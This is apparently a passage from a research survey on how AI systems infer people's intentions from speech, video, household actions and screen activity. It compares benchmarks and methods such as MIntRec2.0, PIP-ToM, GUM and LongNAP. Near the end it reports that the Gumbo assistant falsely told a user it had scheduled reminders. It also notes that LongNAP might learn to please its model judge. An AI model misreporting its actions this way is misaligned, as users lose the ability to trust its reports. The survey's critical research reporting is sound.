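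In the original MIntRec2.0 experiment, people beat ChatGPT by about 30 points after both saw the same ten example conversations, but ChatGPT had only the transcript, while the people also had the sound and picture. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on the words and video frames, without sound or training on MIntRec2.0. It also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on the dataset. *Evolutionary Multimodal Reasoning via Hierarchical Semantic Representation for Intent Recognition* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL with a method called HIER, which groups related details from the words and frames and then looks for relations between the groups. The table covers only clips that fit one of the 30 labels.

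| Model or people | Input | Labelled examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, original test | Words | 10 conversations | 34.5 |
| MAG-BERT, original test | Words, sound, picture | Training set | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | Words, picture | None | 48.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Words, picture | None | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Words, picture | None | 55.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | Words, picture | Training set | 62.7 |
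| Qwen2-VL with HIER | Words, picture | Training set | 64.2 |
| People | Words, sound, picture | 10 conversations | 64.3 |
| People | Words, sound, picture | 100 conversations | 71.0 |

The fine-tuned models may outperform much more capable general models largely because they learned how the annotators used the labels. The labels separate "agree" from "acknowledge" and "inform" from "explain", so a newcomer could understand a speaker perfectly and still pick the wrong one. People's scores support this explanation. They already knew how to interpret conversation, but they improved by almost seven points after seeing more labelled examples.

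On the older MIntRec, HIER scored 80.0% and people scored 85.5%. HIER nearly matched people on jokes (67 against 72) but scored far lower on taunts (24 against 66). Scores for single labels are rough because a rare label may have only about ten test clips.

### Gestures that mean nothing

People also move without expressing anything, and a system that finds a meaning in every movement will make unwarranted assumptions. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with Motion2Mind, a set of 1,022 annotated items based on four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows. A model drafted descriptions of the gestures. People checked the descriptions, then either chose each gesture's meaning in context from Joe Navarro's body-language dictionary, which covers 407 cues, or marked the gesture as having no particular psychological meaning. For example, the dictionary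 links crossed arms with feeling insecure or threatened, but a person may cross their arms because they are cold.

The models received video frames and up to a minute of dialogue, and chose the most likely explanation for a gesture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Gestures with a meaning | Gestures without one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76.3 | 86.3 |
| Non-experts | 63.3 | 73.3 |
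| OpenAI o1 | 64.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.5 | 30.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 66.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.3 | 0.0 |

On meaningful gestures, most of these models did as well as people without special training. They did worse than those people when the gesture meant nothing, and the smallest Qwen model read a meaning into every one. The paper's overall scores, such as 81.3% for experts and 62.5% for o1, don't show this difference. They are also hard to compare, because meaningless gestures made up a much smaller share of the models' questions. The models are now old, so the gaps may have changed in size.

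The dictionary is a questionable standard, however, because it records what people commonly associate with a gesture, which may not be what a particular person felt. Actors may even choose a gesture because audiences will recognise it.

### What one person thinks another feels

In a group, understanding someone's reaction can depend on knowing what they believe about everyone else. *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this with 1,922 questions about 258 videos from Douyin, TikTok and YouTube. In one video, a wife sees a forged medical report saying that her husband is infertile, and he thinks she feels wronged. When he later sees her find the real report, he infers that she feels disbelief and guilt instead. To answer questions about what he thinks she feels, a model has to keep track of what he knows at each moment.

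A model extracted the events and each character's beliefs from the videos, and other models wrote and revised the questions. People then checked the questions against the videos. The models being tested received 64 frames from each video, with or without subtitles. The table shows their percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Questions labelled "Several people" are about what one person thinks another feels.

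| Model | Several people, no subtitles | Several people, subtitles | All questions, no subtitles | All questions, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.2 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 50.6 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 68.2 |

Humans scored 88.8% overall on a sample of 250 questions, and 84.6% on those about several people. Every model in the table scored higher with subtitles, so missing dialogue accounts for part of the models' shortfall without them.

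Hu and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of two larger Qwen models by type. On questions about a moment before a revelation, the models' most common mistake was using information that the character did not have yet. On questions about the moment after the revelation, it was "unwarranted affective deduction", in which a model attributes a feeling that the evidence doesn't support.

The training addressed this problem in two stages. The small Qwen model first learned from worked examples that go from clues to a character's mental state to an answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded both correct answers and reasoning that kept to the right character's viewpoint, matched the record of what each character believed and was supported by the frames and subtitles, so a lucky guess earned less than a justified answer. On questions about several people, the total gain was 13.4 points, of which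 the rewards for reasoning added 3.3. The error analysis covered only models without this training, so it is unclear whether unsupported deductions became rarer.

### What the labels record

Annotators of these clips record what a character seems to intend. Writers invented that intention, and an actor performed it for an audience that had to understand it in seconds. People in ordinary conversation are often less clear. The agreement of 0.69 in MIntRec2.0 measures only whether annotators choose the same label. If a character flatters the boss to get a day off, all three annotators may choose "praise" and miss the purpose. The private notes in *ThoughtTrace* are closer to intention labels in this respect, because the users wrote them about themselves.

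The labels also describe the kind of remark someone makes more often than what they want to achieve. A customer who complains may want a refund, a repair or an apology, and a system that correctly recognises a complaint still has to find out which. Annotators who must pick one label per clip from a fixed list cannot record this purpose as well as the complaint. Zhang and colleagues defend the single label with a check in which annotators could choose up to three intentions, and which found a second one in only 4.2% of the test clips. But the annotators had to choose from the same list, so the check provides little evidence about purposes that the list omits.

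Selecting clips by majority vote removes some of the most useful examples for teaching a model when to be unsure, because the clips that annotators disagreed on most were discarded. Majority voting also gives a clip with a two-to-one vote the same label as one with a unanimous vote. Training on the share of votes each label received would preserve some of the uncertainty.

Expressions also differ between people and cultures. A flat voice may signal sarcasm in one speaker but be normal for another. Zhang and colleagues, whose clips come from three American comedies, warn that their data may not represent different cultures well, which could lead a system to misunderstand people or repeat stereotypes. A system trained on these clips could misread someone who shows politeness or annoyance differently from a sitcom character.

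All the experiments in this section scored models on recorded or previously collected material. None put a trained system into live conversations and counted how often it acted on a wrong assumption about the user. In such a test, researchers would compare the same assistant with and without the training, and ask users afterwards what they had meant. They would also have to count needless interruptions, because an assistant that interprets every frown as annoyance could make more unwarranted assumptions than one that relies only on words.

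## Working out goals from video of people acting

A person's actions often reveal more about their goal than their face or voice does. Someone who opens the fridge, looks inside and closes it again was probably looking for something that wasn't there. Household robots and assistants with cameras could use this evidence to help without being asked.

The standard method is inverse planning, in which Bayes' rule starts from actions instead of words. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes an observer who takes the process by which they would choose their own actions and runs it in reverse, from the actions back to the beliefs and desires behind them. The observer assumes that people act roughly sensibly given what they want and believe, and asks which goal and beliefs would make the observed actions likely:

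P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal, beliefs) × P(first action | goal, beliefs) × P(second action | goal, beliefs) × …

The formula includes beliefs because people act on what they think is true, even when it isn't. Their beliefs can also change between actions.

To make "roughly sensibly" precise, researchers often use

P(action | goal, beliefs) = exp(β × value of this action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all possible actions

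The value measures how well an action serves the goal according to the person's beliefs, and β measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. If β is 0, the person acts at random, and their actions reveal nothing about their goal. When β is large, the person almost always chooses the best action.

Suppose a kitchen has glasses in the near cupboard and plates in the far one. A man walks past the near cupboard, opens the far one, looks inside and closes it without taking anything. Opening the cupboard he thinks holds what he wants has a value of 1, and opening the other has a value of 0. With β at 2, he opens the one he thinks is right with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the other with probability 0.12. The same rule gives the probability that he then closes the door empty-handed, which is 0.12 if he wanted a plate, since he would probably take one, and 0.88 if he wanted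 a glass. The table shows how the two actions change the probability of each explanation, starting from invented priors.

| Explanation | Before he acts | After he opens the far cupboard | After he closes it empty-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a plate and knows where they are | 45% | 74% | 27% |
| Wants a glass, knows where they are, but opens the wrong door | 45% | 10% | 27% |
| Wants a glass and wrongly thinks they are in the far cupboard | 10% | 16% | 45% |

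The first action suggests the man wants a plate, and the second makes a glass more likely. The result also depends on β. With β at 5, the system would give a 94% probability that the man was mistaken about where the glasses were, and would almost rule out an absent-minded slip. A system that overrates people's reliability therefore draws overly strong conclusions from each movement.

### Simulated people with known goals

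To test such inferences, researchers need to know what the person in a video wanted. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) solves this by simulating the people. A program chooses an apartment, places objects in it and gives a simulated person a goal, such as finding a wine glass. A planner, software that works out a sequence of actions, then moves the person around. The person can see only objects in the same room that are not inside a closed container, and the program records what they believe at each step. Because the program assigns the goal, the intention label is exact and nobody has to interpret the video to produce it.

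The benchmark has 134 videos and 600 questions, half about goals and half about beliefs, each with two possible answers. Many questions require both the video and a written description. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table without taking it and may be heading for the microwave. According to the description, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. To tell whether she wants a cupcake or a wine glass, a model needs the video to rule out the glass and the description to locate the cupcake.

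A second program, which has access to the planner, checks which goals and beliefs could have produced the actions so far. One answer comes from the goals and beliefs that are still possible, and the other from those the program has ruled out. So the correct answer is the one that fits the evidence, which is a good standard for judging whether a model makes unwarranted assumptions. But one answer always fits clearly better, so the benchmark never tests whether a model can recognise that the evidence is insufficient.

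Jin and colleagues also developed an inverse-planning method, BIP-ALM, which works in four steps:

1. Software turns the video into a list of facts, such as which objects are in which container, and GPT-4 does the same for the text.
2. GPT-4 turns each possible answer into a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief.
3. The method works out what the person could have seen by each step, and so what they would believe.
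4. A small language model estimates how likely each observed action would be under each hypothesis. The method multiplies these probabilities and picks the hypothesis with the higher total.

For example, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains no water glass. Assuming she wants a water glass, the model assigns this action 1.82 times the probability if she believes there is one inside as if she doesn't. The method correctly infers that she falsely believes there is one inside, whereas GPT-4 gives the opposite answer.

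BIP-ALM has no separate β because the language model's probabilities serve the same purpose. The researchers fine-tuned the language model on 20,000 examples from 1,000 further videos, each pairing a situation, a goal and a belief with the action that the simulated person took. The next table gives the original accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| | Beliefs | Goals | All questions |
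|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| BIP-ALM with fine-tuned LLaMA 2 | 80.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, not fine-tuned | 66.0 | 53.3 | 59.7 |
| Video-LLaMA 2, fine-tuned | 51.3 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4V | 55.3 | 34.7 | 44.0 |

GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, scored below chance on goals because it kept making the same mistake. When someone opened a container and closed it without taking anything, the model answered only 4% of questions about that person's goal correctly. Jin and colleagues suspect it inferred that the person must want something in the container, an inference that the man's second action in the kitchen should prevent.

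The kind of training made a large difference. Video-LLaMA 2 still did no better than chance after being fine-tuned to describe the training videos, while training LLaMA 2 to predict actions from goals and beliefs raised BIP-ALM's accuracy by 17 points. However, BIP-ALM had some help with vision, because the simulator supplied exact object outlines and the person's exact posture.

### Helping, hindering and lying

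In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to two people who may help each other, hinder each other or act independently. They used the same simulator, VirtualHome, to create 225 scenes and wrote 900 questions with three possible answers each. They deliberately split the information in each scene, so that either the two people talk and the video shows what they do, or the text describes one half of the event and the video shows the other.

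In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to the bedroom cabinet, where there isn't one. She may be trying to hinder him, or she may be trying to help but be mistaken. Because both explanations fit, the question states that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, which leaves only hindering. All the questions include an assumption like this. A household robot wouldn't be given one, so it would have to work out both what Jessica knew and what she meant to do. If it assumed that she knew, it could take an honest mistake for a lie.

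Shi and colleagues' own method, LIMP, relies on general models without fine-tuning them. Gemini 1.5 Pro first lists what each person does and says in the video. GPT-4o combines this list with the text and fills in gaps. If the video shows only that someone "grabs some object" and the text suggests it was juice, GPT-4o adds the juice. It then turns each answer into a hypothesis, H, about three things: what the person believes about the world, whether they want to help, and what they think the other person wants. Finally, GPT-4o estimates how likely each action and remark would be:

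P(H | events) ∝ P(H) × product over all steps of [P(action | earlier events, H) × P(remark | earlier events, H)]

If Jessica has just seen the magazine on a table and wants to help Kevin, she is unlikely to send him to the cabinet. If she wants to hinder him, she is much more likely to do so. Shi and colleagues argue that a language model finds it easier to produce a lie for someone with a given goal than to recognise one, and this calculation makes use of that difference.

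LIMP answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.5% for people, 56.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone and 50.6% for GPT-4o alone. Without the inverse-planning step, LIMP's accuracy fell to 55.3%, so this step accounts for most of the gain. Filling in gaps raised the accuracy of the list of actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. However, Gemini sometimes reported that a person had taken something from the fridge when they had only opened and closed it. The text couldn't correct this kind of error, so LIMP inferred the person's goal from an action that never happened.

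### Choosing what to infer, and from whose viewpoint

BIP-ALM and LIMP infer a set of mental states fixed in advance. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a method that chooses them for each question. The method proposes relevant variables, such as a goal, a belief or what the person can see, along with the moments that matter. It runs inverse planning with these, uses the result to revise them, and tries again. This makes it more flexible, since a question about someone who can see the whole room may need different variables from one about someone searching closed cupboards.

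All these methods need a language model that can predict what a sensible person would do next, which is harder in longer tasks. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) found that smaller models quickly lost accuracy at planning household activities as the number of steps grew. Only larger models, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, maintained their accuracy.

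Another common error is to attribute knowledge to a person who never had the chance to acquire it. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, developed PIP-ToM to prevent this. It adds three steps to an existing inverse-planning model:

1. It keeps a separate record for each person of what they saw, did, said and heard, and notes the source of each item. If Jessica says the magazine is in the cabinet, Kevin's record shows that he heard her say so, not that it is true.
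2. It works out which items in the record bear on the question. An empty cupboard that someone has looked into counts against their believing that the magazine is there, but a cupboard they never opened counts neither way.
3. It adjusts the original model's scores accordingly.

The adjustment is

new score = min(1, old score × factor)

where the factor is above 1 for supporting evidence, below 1 for contrary evidence and exactly 1 if the record doesn't settle the matter. With an invented factor of 0.5, a score of 0.6 would fall to 0.3. Missing evidence leaves the score alone, so the method doesn't treat ignorance as if it were evidence.

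To test the first step, Liao and colleagues adapted 50 short stories in which someone moves an object, either in front of a character or behind their back. When the character had not seen the move, GPT-4o with PIP-ToM correctly identified 99% of the time where the character thought the object was. Without the separate records, it was right only 22% of the time, and all 78 of its mistakes gave the object's actual location. GPT-4o tracked the object correctly with and without the records, so its errors came entirely from overlooking that the character had not seen the move.

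The table gives current scores on the two household benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MuMA-ToM, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 85.4 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 |

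GPT-5.4 on its own now infers beliefs as accurately as people do, but its accuracy on goals is no better than chance. PIP-ToM closes the gap on goals. With GPT-4o, its accuracy on goals fell from 90.3% to 76.0% when the separate records were removed, and to 70.5% when it no longer matched evidence to the question or made the score adjustment that follows from that matching. PIP-ToM and AutoToM started from the same prepared list of events, so the difference between them comes from the reasoning, and their scores are little evidence of how well either would handle raw video.

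Even working out what someone can see is difficult from raw video. Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, asked models to predict where a second person would think the camera wearer was. The models often assumed that this second person could see what was behind them. A method that first estimates which way the person is facing, then considers only what they could see or hear, raised accuracy from 34% to 51%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this direction from video only 60% of the time. Errors in these estimates carry over into any separate record kept for each person.

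### Training on recorded video

Inverse planning compares hypotheses that someone has supplied, but a robot watching a person has no list of possible goals. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained one model to produce such a list and another to choose from it. The first takes a video and a question and proposes five possible goals. The second compares them with the video and selects the most likely one. Both are versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model for images and video. The researchers added small components to it and trained only those.

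The training data come from IntentQA, a collection of videos with questions about why people did something, how they pursued an intention, or what happened before or after. In one video, a man points at a screen to direct a child's attention. Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. The first model learned to produce all five answers, and the second learned to pick the correct one. Four-fifths of the answers the first model learned to produce were therefore wrong answers written for a test, which may not resemble the goals a careful observer would consider.

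When choosing from IntentQA's five supplied answers, the second model was correct on 85.2% of the test set, compared with 78.5% for people. The paper bases its claim to match human performance on this result, which doesn't test the ability to propose goals. The researchers also had the models produce their own answers, and compared the wording with the correct answer. The two-stage method scored 19.2 out of 100 for shared words, while a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model without extra training scored 19.8. The Qwen3-VL model was also slightly ahead on two of the other three similarity measures, and well ahead on the third, which compares overall meaning (41.0 against 34.7). Such measures can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but they give no evidence that the training improved open-ended inference.

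Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the people in the videos never deceive anyone or pursue something they cannot achieve. This lets the researchers treat a goal and an intention as the same thing, but it excludes cases such as Jessica's.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, changed what happens inside a model instead of retraining it. Their method, VisionToM, acts on attention heads, components that control which parts of the input affect the model's processing at each point. The researchers recorded the heads' activity with correct and incorrect answers, and with normal video frames and frames altered to mislead the model. They then found the heads whose activity best distinguished these cases and calculated a correction from the bad pattern to the good one. When the model answers a new question, the method adds the correction:

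new activity = original activity + α × correction

where α sets its strength.

EgoToM is a benchmark of real first-person videos, with questions about the camera wearer's goal, their beliefs and what they will do next. Liu and colleagues used 30% of it to calculate the corrections and the other 70% to test them. The table shows the percent accuracy of two open 7-billion-parameter models.

| | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
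|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video with VisionToM | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with VisionToM | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| People | 88 | 72 | 78 |

A random change of the same kind had almost no effect, and reversing the correction made both models much worse. Together, these results are good evidence that the correction works as intended. Even with the correction, both models remained far behind people on beliefs and next actions.

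Liu and colleagues also let the models answer in their own words and had two other models judge whether every claim was true and whether the answer was informative. This comes closer to measuring unsupported claims than a multiple-choice test does. On questions about goals, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's answers judged informative rose from 14% before the change to 46% afterwards, without lowering the share judged true, which went from 76% to 78%. On questions about beliefs, the share judged true rose only from 29% to 34%.

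### How realistic are simulated households?

The simulated people in MMToM-QA act sensibly because a planner chooses their actions. Inverse planning assumes that people act sensibly, so it has an advantage on this test. Real people forget why they came into a room, do two things at once or open a cupboard out of habit. By contrast, every person in MMToM-QA is looking for an object, and everyone in MuMA-ToM is helping, hindering or acting independently.

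Jin and colleagues ran a small test with human behaviour. Three people with no experience of the system controlled the simulated person in two new apartments, which produced 40 videos and 120 questions. BIP-ALM scored 77.0%, almost the same as on the main test. This shows that the method doesn't depend on the exact way the planner behaves. But the researchers assigned the goals, and the participants could do only what the simulator allowed.

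Human scores suggest that real behaviour is harder to interpret than simulated behaviour. People answered 97.5% of belief questions correctly in MMToM-QA, which uses simulated households, and 72% in EgoToM, which uses real video, although the tests differ in their questions and answer formats. A system trained on simulated households may therefore overestimate how much real actions reveal, which is the same error as setting β too high.

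### Acting, waiting or asking

A wrong inference matters more when a robot acts on it. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces 590 scenes in two home simulators, in which a robot has to notice that someone has a false belief or is looking for something, and then help. In one type of scene, Alice comes back for an object that someone moved while she was away. Five trained annotators recorded what the robot should perceive, infer, decide and do in each scene.

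The models tended to guess a person's goal from the room instead of the person's movements. In a kitchen, a model might conclude that someone wanted to clean the kitchenware when they were searching for something that another person had taken. In a bedroom, it might assume that someone wanted to make the bed when they had only come to fetch something. The setting made these goals plausible, but the person's actions did not support them.

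Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the annotators' reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for matching it. The reward depends on the number of matching steps, the number of matching pairs of neighbouring steps, the longest run of steps in the same order, and whether each belief is attributed to the right person. The trained model beat GPT-4o by 12.8% on decisions and 12.5% on actions. But GPT-4o's accuracy on actions was only 2.9%, so the trained model still rarely produced the right plan. The robot gets credit for asking Alice what she needs only if the annotators' plan includes that question, however uncertain the robot is.

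To ask at the right moment, a robot would need to compare asking with both acting and waiting. In the kitchen example, it could offer the man a plate as soon as he opens the far cupboard. It would be 74% sure he wants one, and asking would be worth 0.26, just above the 0.25 penalty used earlier for the figure. But if there is no hurry, the robot loses nothing by watching. When he closes the cupboard, a glass becomes the better guess, and asking would be worth 0.27. If he then opens the near cupboard, the probability of a glass rises to 95%, and asking is worth only 0.05. If he stops and looks around instead, the robot has learned little more and should probably ask.

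This comparison needs reliable probabilities, and none of the methods in this section has been shown to provide them. Liao and colleagues point out that PIP-ToM's final scores are not necessarily well-calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.9 may not mean the method is right 90% of the time. IntentVLM's second model learns to select one goal however close the alternatives are. Requiring a model to ask a question can help even without such probabilities. *Hidden in Plain Sight* found this for flawed requests about images, but a robot that asked before every action would not be useful in a kitchen.

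## Learning from screens, clicks and phone use

A computer or phone can record its user's actions more exactly than a camera in a kitchen. Screenshots and clicks show which file someone had open, what they searched for and which message they had just read. People type requests with this recent activity in mind, so it can make clear what they mean. In the figure example, the failed upload made it more likely that "smaller" meant file size.

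Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) give an example from writing their own paper, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*. The first author typed "help me with this section", and an ordinary assistant asked which section. A second assistant had notes inferred from the author's screen. According to these notes, the author was working on the applications section and had recently read an article on "calm computing", and an advisor had mentioned interface agents. The second assistant drafted a paragraph connecting these topics. The notes had identified the section but not the kind of help the author wanted. The assistant assumed the author wanted new text, but the author might have wanted comments on the existing text.

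### From screenshots to statements about the user

The notes came from a General User Model, or GUM, which is a list of statements about a person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Unlike Lumière, which covered only Excel, a GUM can cover anything on the screen. Building one requires no training. Two existing open models do the work in four steps:

1. **Observe.** When the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot, and a model describes what it shows and what the user did.
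2. **Propose.** A second model explains what this suggests about the user, writes new statements and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10.
3. **Retrieve.** The program looks up earlier statements on the same subject. Statements about passing matters lose weight faster than lasting ones, such as the user's occupation.
4. **Revise.** The second model compares old and new statements, along with the observations behind them, and rewrites the statements and their confidence.

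In one example, the GUM generated a statement that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the GUM revised the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distracted the user, and raised the confidence to 10. The author admits that this was true, but the evidence was thin. Two events can show that someone is interested in ice cream, but not that it regularly distracts them, because looking at recipes while writing may be a planned break.

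Shaikh and colleagues tested GUMs built from the last 200 emails of 18 people, who judged whether the statements about them were accurate. To measure how well the confidence matched these judgements, the researchers used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for an accurate statement and 0 for an inaccurate one, and lower scores are better. A statement with a confidence of 0.8 adds 0.04 if it is accurate and 0.64 if it isn't.

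Participants judged 76% of the full system's statements accurate, including every statement given the maximum confidence. Without retrieval, accuracy was 73%, which is not a significant difference, but the Brier score worsened from 0.17 to 0.36. Retrieval therefore improved the confidence ratings more than the accuracy of the statements. The researchers call the full system well calibrated, but a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, almost the same.

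In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of its statements accurate, but its confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.17 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.79. Most of the error came from too little confidence in accurate statements. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because it is more likely to lead to a needless question than an unwarranted assumption.

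These five people also used Gumbo, an assistant that uses the GUM to suggest tasks and carry some of them out. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant, it planned a cross-country move by working backwards from the moving date and taking the budget into account. Another 21% were on the right track but failed in execution. Gumbo told one user that it had scheduled reminders, although it couldn't. It also suggested things people had already done. One participant wanted it to ask questions when its confidence was low, such as whether they knew PowerPoint. All five knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew, which may have made them more forgiving.

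### Labelling activity without the user's help

Training a model on everyday activity requires descriptions of what people did, which are tedious to write by hand. In March 2026, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues released NAPsack, a program that writes these descriptions automatically (*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*). It saves screenshots from just before and after the user clicks, scrolls or types. A model then receives the screenshots in batches of 60 and writes short descriptions, such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar".

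The researchers tested NAPsack on three ten-minute recordings of computer use. Two of the researchers had written 354 descriptions of these recordings by hand. A model judge scored how similar NAPsack's descriptions were to the handwritten ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two researchers also compared the versions themselves, and the table shows how often they preferred each one.

| Version | Similarity | Preferred by people | Storage |
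|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording at once | 0.48 | 19.2% | 295 MB |
| Batches of 60 frames | 0.57 | 45.4% | 295 MB |
| Batches, only frames around the user's actions | 0.60 | 49.6% | 76 MB |
| The same, with clicks and keystrokes | 0.70 | 85.8% | 76 MB |

They then applied NAPsack to Screenomics, an existing collection of phone recordings, selecting 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day during four weeks in March and April 2021. From 1.9 million screenshots covering about 1,800 hours of use, NAPsack produced descriptions of 359,219 actions. Screenomics did not record taps or keystrokes, so the labels come from a version of NAPsack closer to the third row of the table than the fourth. The test with human labels didn't include phones, so the quality of the phone labels is uncertain.

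### Predicting what someone will do next

The researchers used these labels to train LongNAP, a model that predicts a person's next eight actions from their last 16. It builds on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and works in two stages.

In the first stage, LongNAP reasons about what the user is doing and uses this reasoning to search a memory of its past inferences about the same person. If a researcher has just opened critical reviews of a paper, LongNAP might retrieve inferences that this person puts off writing, shares work with coauthors and prefers the messaging program Slack. In the second stage, it combines these inferences with the current activity and predicts that the person will check the results of past experiments, open Slack and message the coauthors.

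LongNAP makes several attempts at each prediction. Once the user has acted, a model judge compares each attempt with what the user did and scores it from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards to train LongNAP's reasoning and searches as well as its predictions. The reasoning behind the best attempt goes into memory. Training follows the order of events, so the memory never contains anything from the future.

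For the main test, the researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on two weeks of data, used the third week to choose settings and tested on the fourth. They also trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, with a separate memory for each. The table shows how similar the predictions were, on average, to what people did.

| Model | Person seen in training | New person |
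|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted with past examples | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 0.26 |

For people seen in training, LongNAP scored 79% higher than fine-tuning and 39% higher than the best prompted model. On a subset of users, removing the reasoning lowered its score to 0.30, and removing retrieval lowered it to 0.32. With five new people, its lead over Gemini shrank to 13%, and it had no lead for two of them. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from training on one person's habits.

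Gemini 3.0 Flash judged LongNAP's outputs in both training and testing, so LongNAP could have learned to produce outputs that this judge scores highly. This is less likely to explain the gain because LongNAP also won 79% of its comparisons with the other methods when two of the researchers did the judging.

LongNAP's absolute accuracy is still low. Only 17.1% of its predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main activity was right even if some details or the order were wrong. To estimate confidence, the researchers generated 20 predictions for each case and measured how much those predictions agreed. In the tenth of cases with the most agreement, 26% of predictions reached 0.5, so an assistant that acted only on its most confident predictions would still be wrong about three times in four.

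### Why a correct prediction is not enough

Even a perfect prediction of someone's next action would not show why they took it. In the figure example, the person might next open the export settings, where they could change either the dimensions or the file size. LongNAP would earn the same reward for predicting that they open the settings, whichever they wanted to change.

The reasoning that LongNAP saves often includes guesses about a person's motives, but the reward depends only on the predicted actions. A wrong explanation that leads to a correct prediction can therefore enter the memory and influence later inferences. Shaikh and colleagues leave the question of the reasoning's accuracy for future work.

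Habits can also conflict with what people want. If someone watches videos whenever difficult reviews arrive, a model trained to predict their behaviour learns this pattern. The researchers also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that carries them out. If LongNAP accurately predicted this person's behaviour, SleepWalk would start the video. The researchers acknowledge that people who procrastinate may not want a model that helps them do it.

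### Recovering the goal behind a series of actions

A more direct approach is to train or test a model on inferring the goal itself. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) took recordings of people carrying out assigned tasks on websites and Android phones, and asked others to work out each task from the screens and actions. The observers identified the task in 80% of web cases and 76% of phone cases.

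Some failures were unavoidable. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may want that restaurant, any sushi or just somewhere nearby to eat. In another case, the task was to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on, so the recording showed only a visit to the settings. On the phone recordings, two observers agreed 94% of the time, far more often than they matched the real task. Agreement between observers is therefore weak evidence that they have identified an intention.

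In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 67.5 hours of novices thinking aloud while using programs such as Photoshop and Excel, and derived intention labels from what they said. The researchers tested models on the screen recordings alone, which can be ambiguous. Repeatedly undoing an action, for example, can mean that someone is confused or that they are carefully refining a design.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of eight models at this task, picked the right intention from four options 71% of the time but detected only 9% of the moments when people needed help. Models often misclassified frustration as purposeful work. When the researchers gave Claude the user's state of mind and intention, its accuracy at choosing the right kind of help rose from 55% to 83%. But the labels for intentions and for help came from the same narration, so the intention may partly have revealed the answer.

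Newer datasets cover more apps and messier activity. *Act2Intention* (2026) links 72,511 intentions to over 700,000 actions in 52 phone apps, with some of the data generated automatically. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on continuous screenshots in which several intentions overlap and some activity is irrelevant.

### Training a model not to invent details

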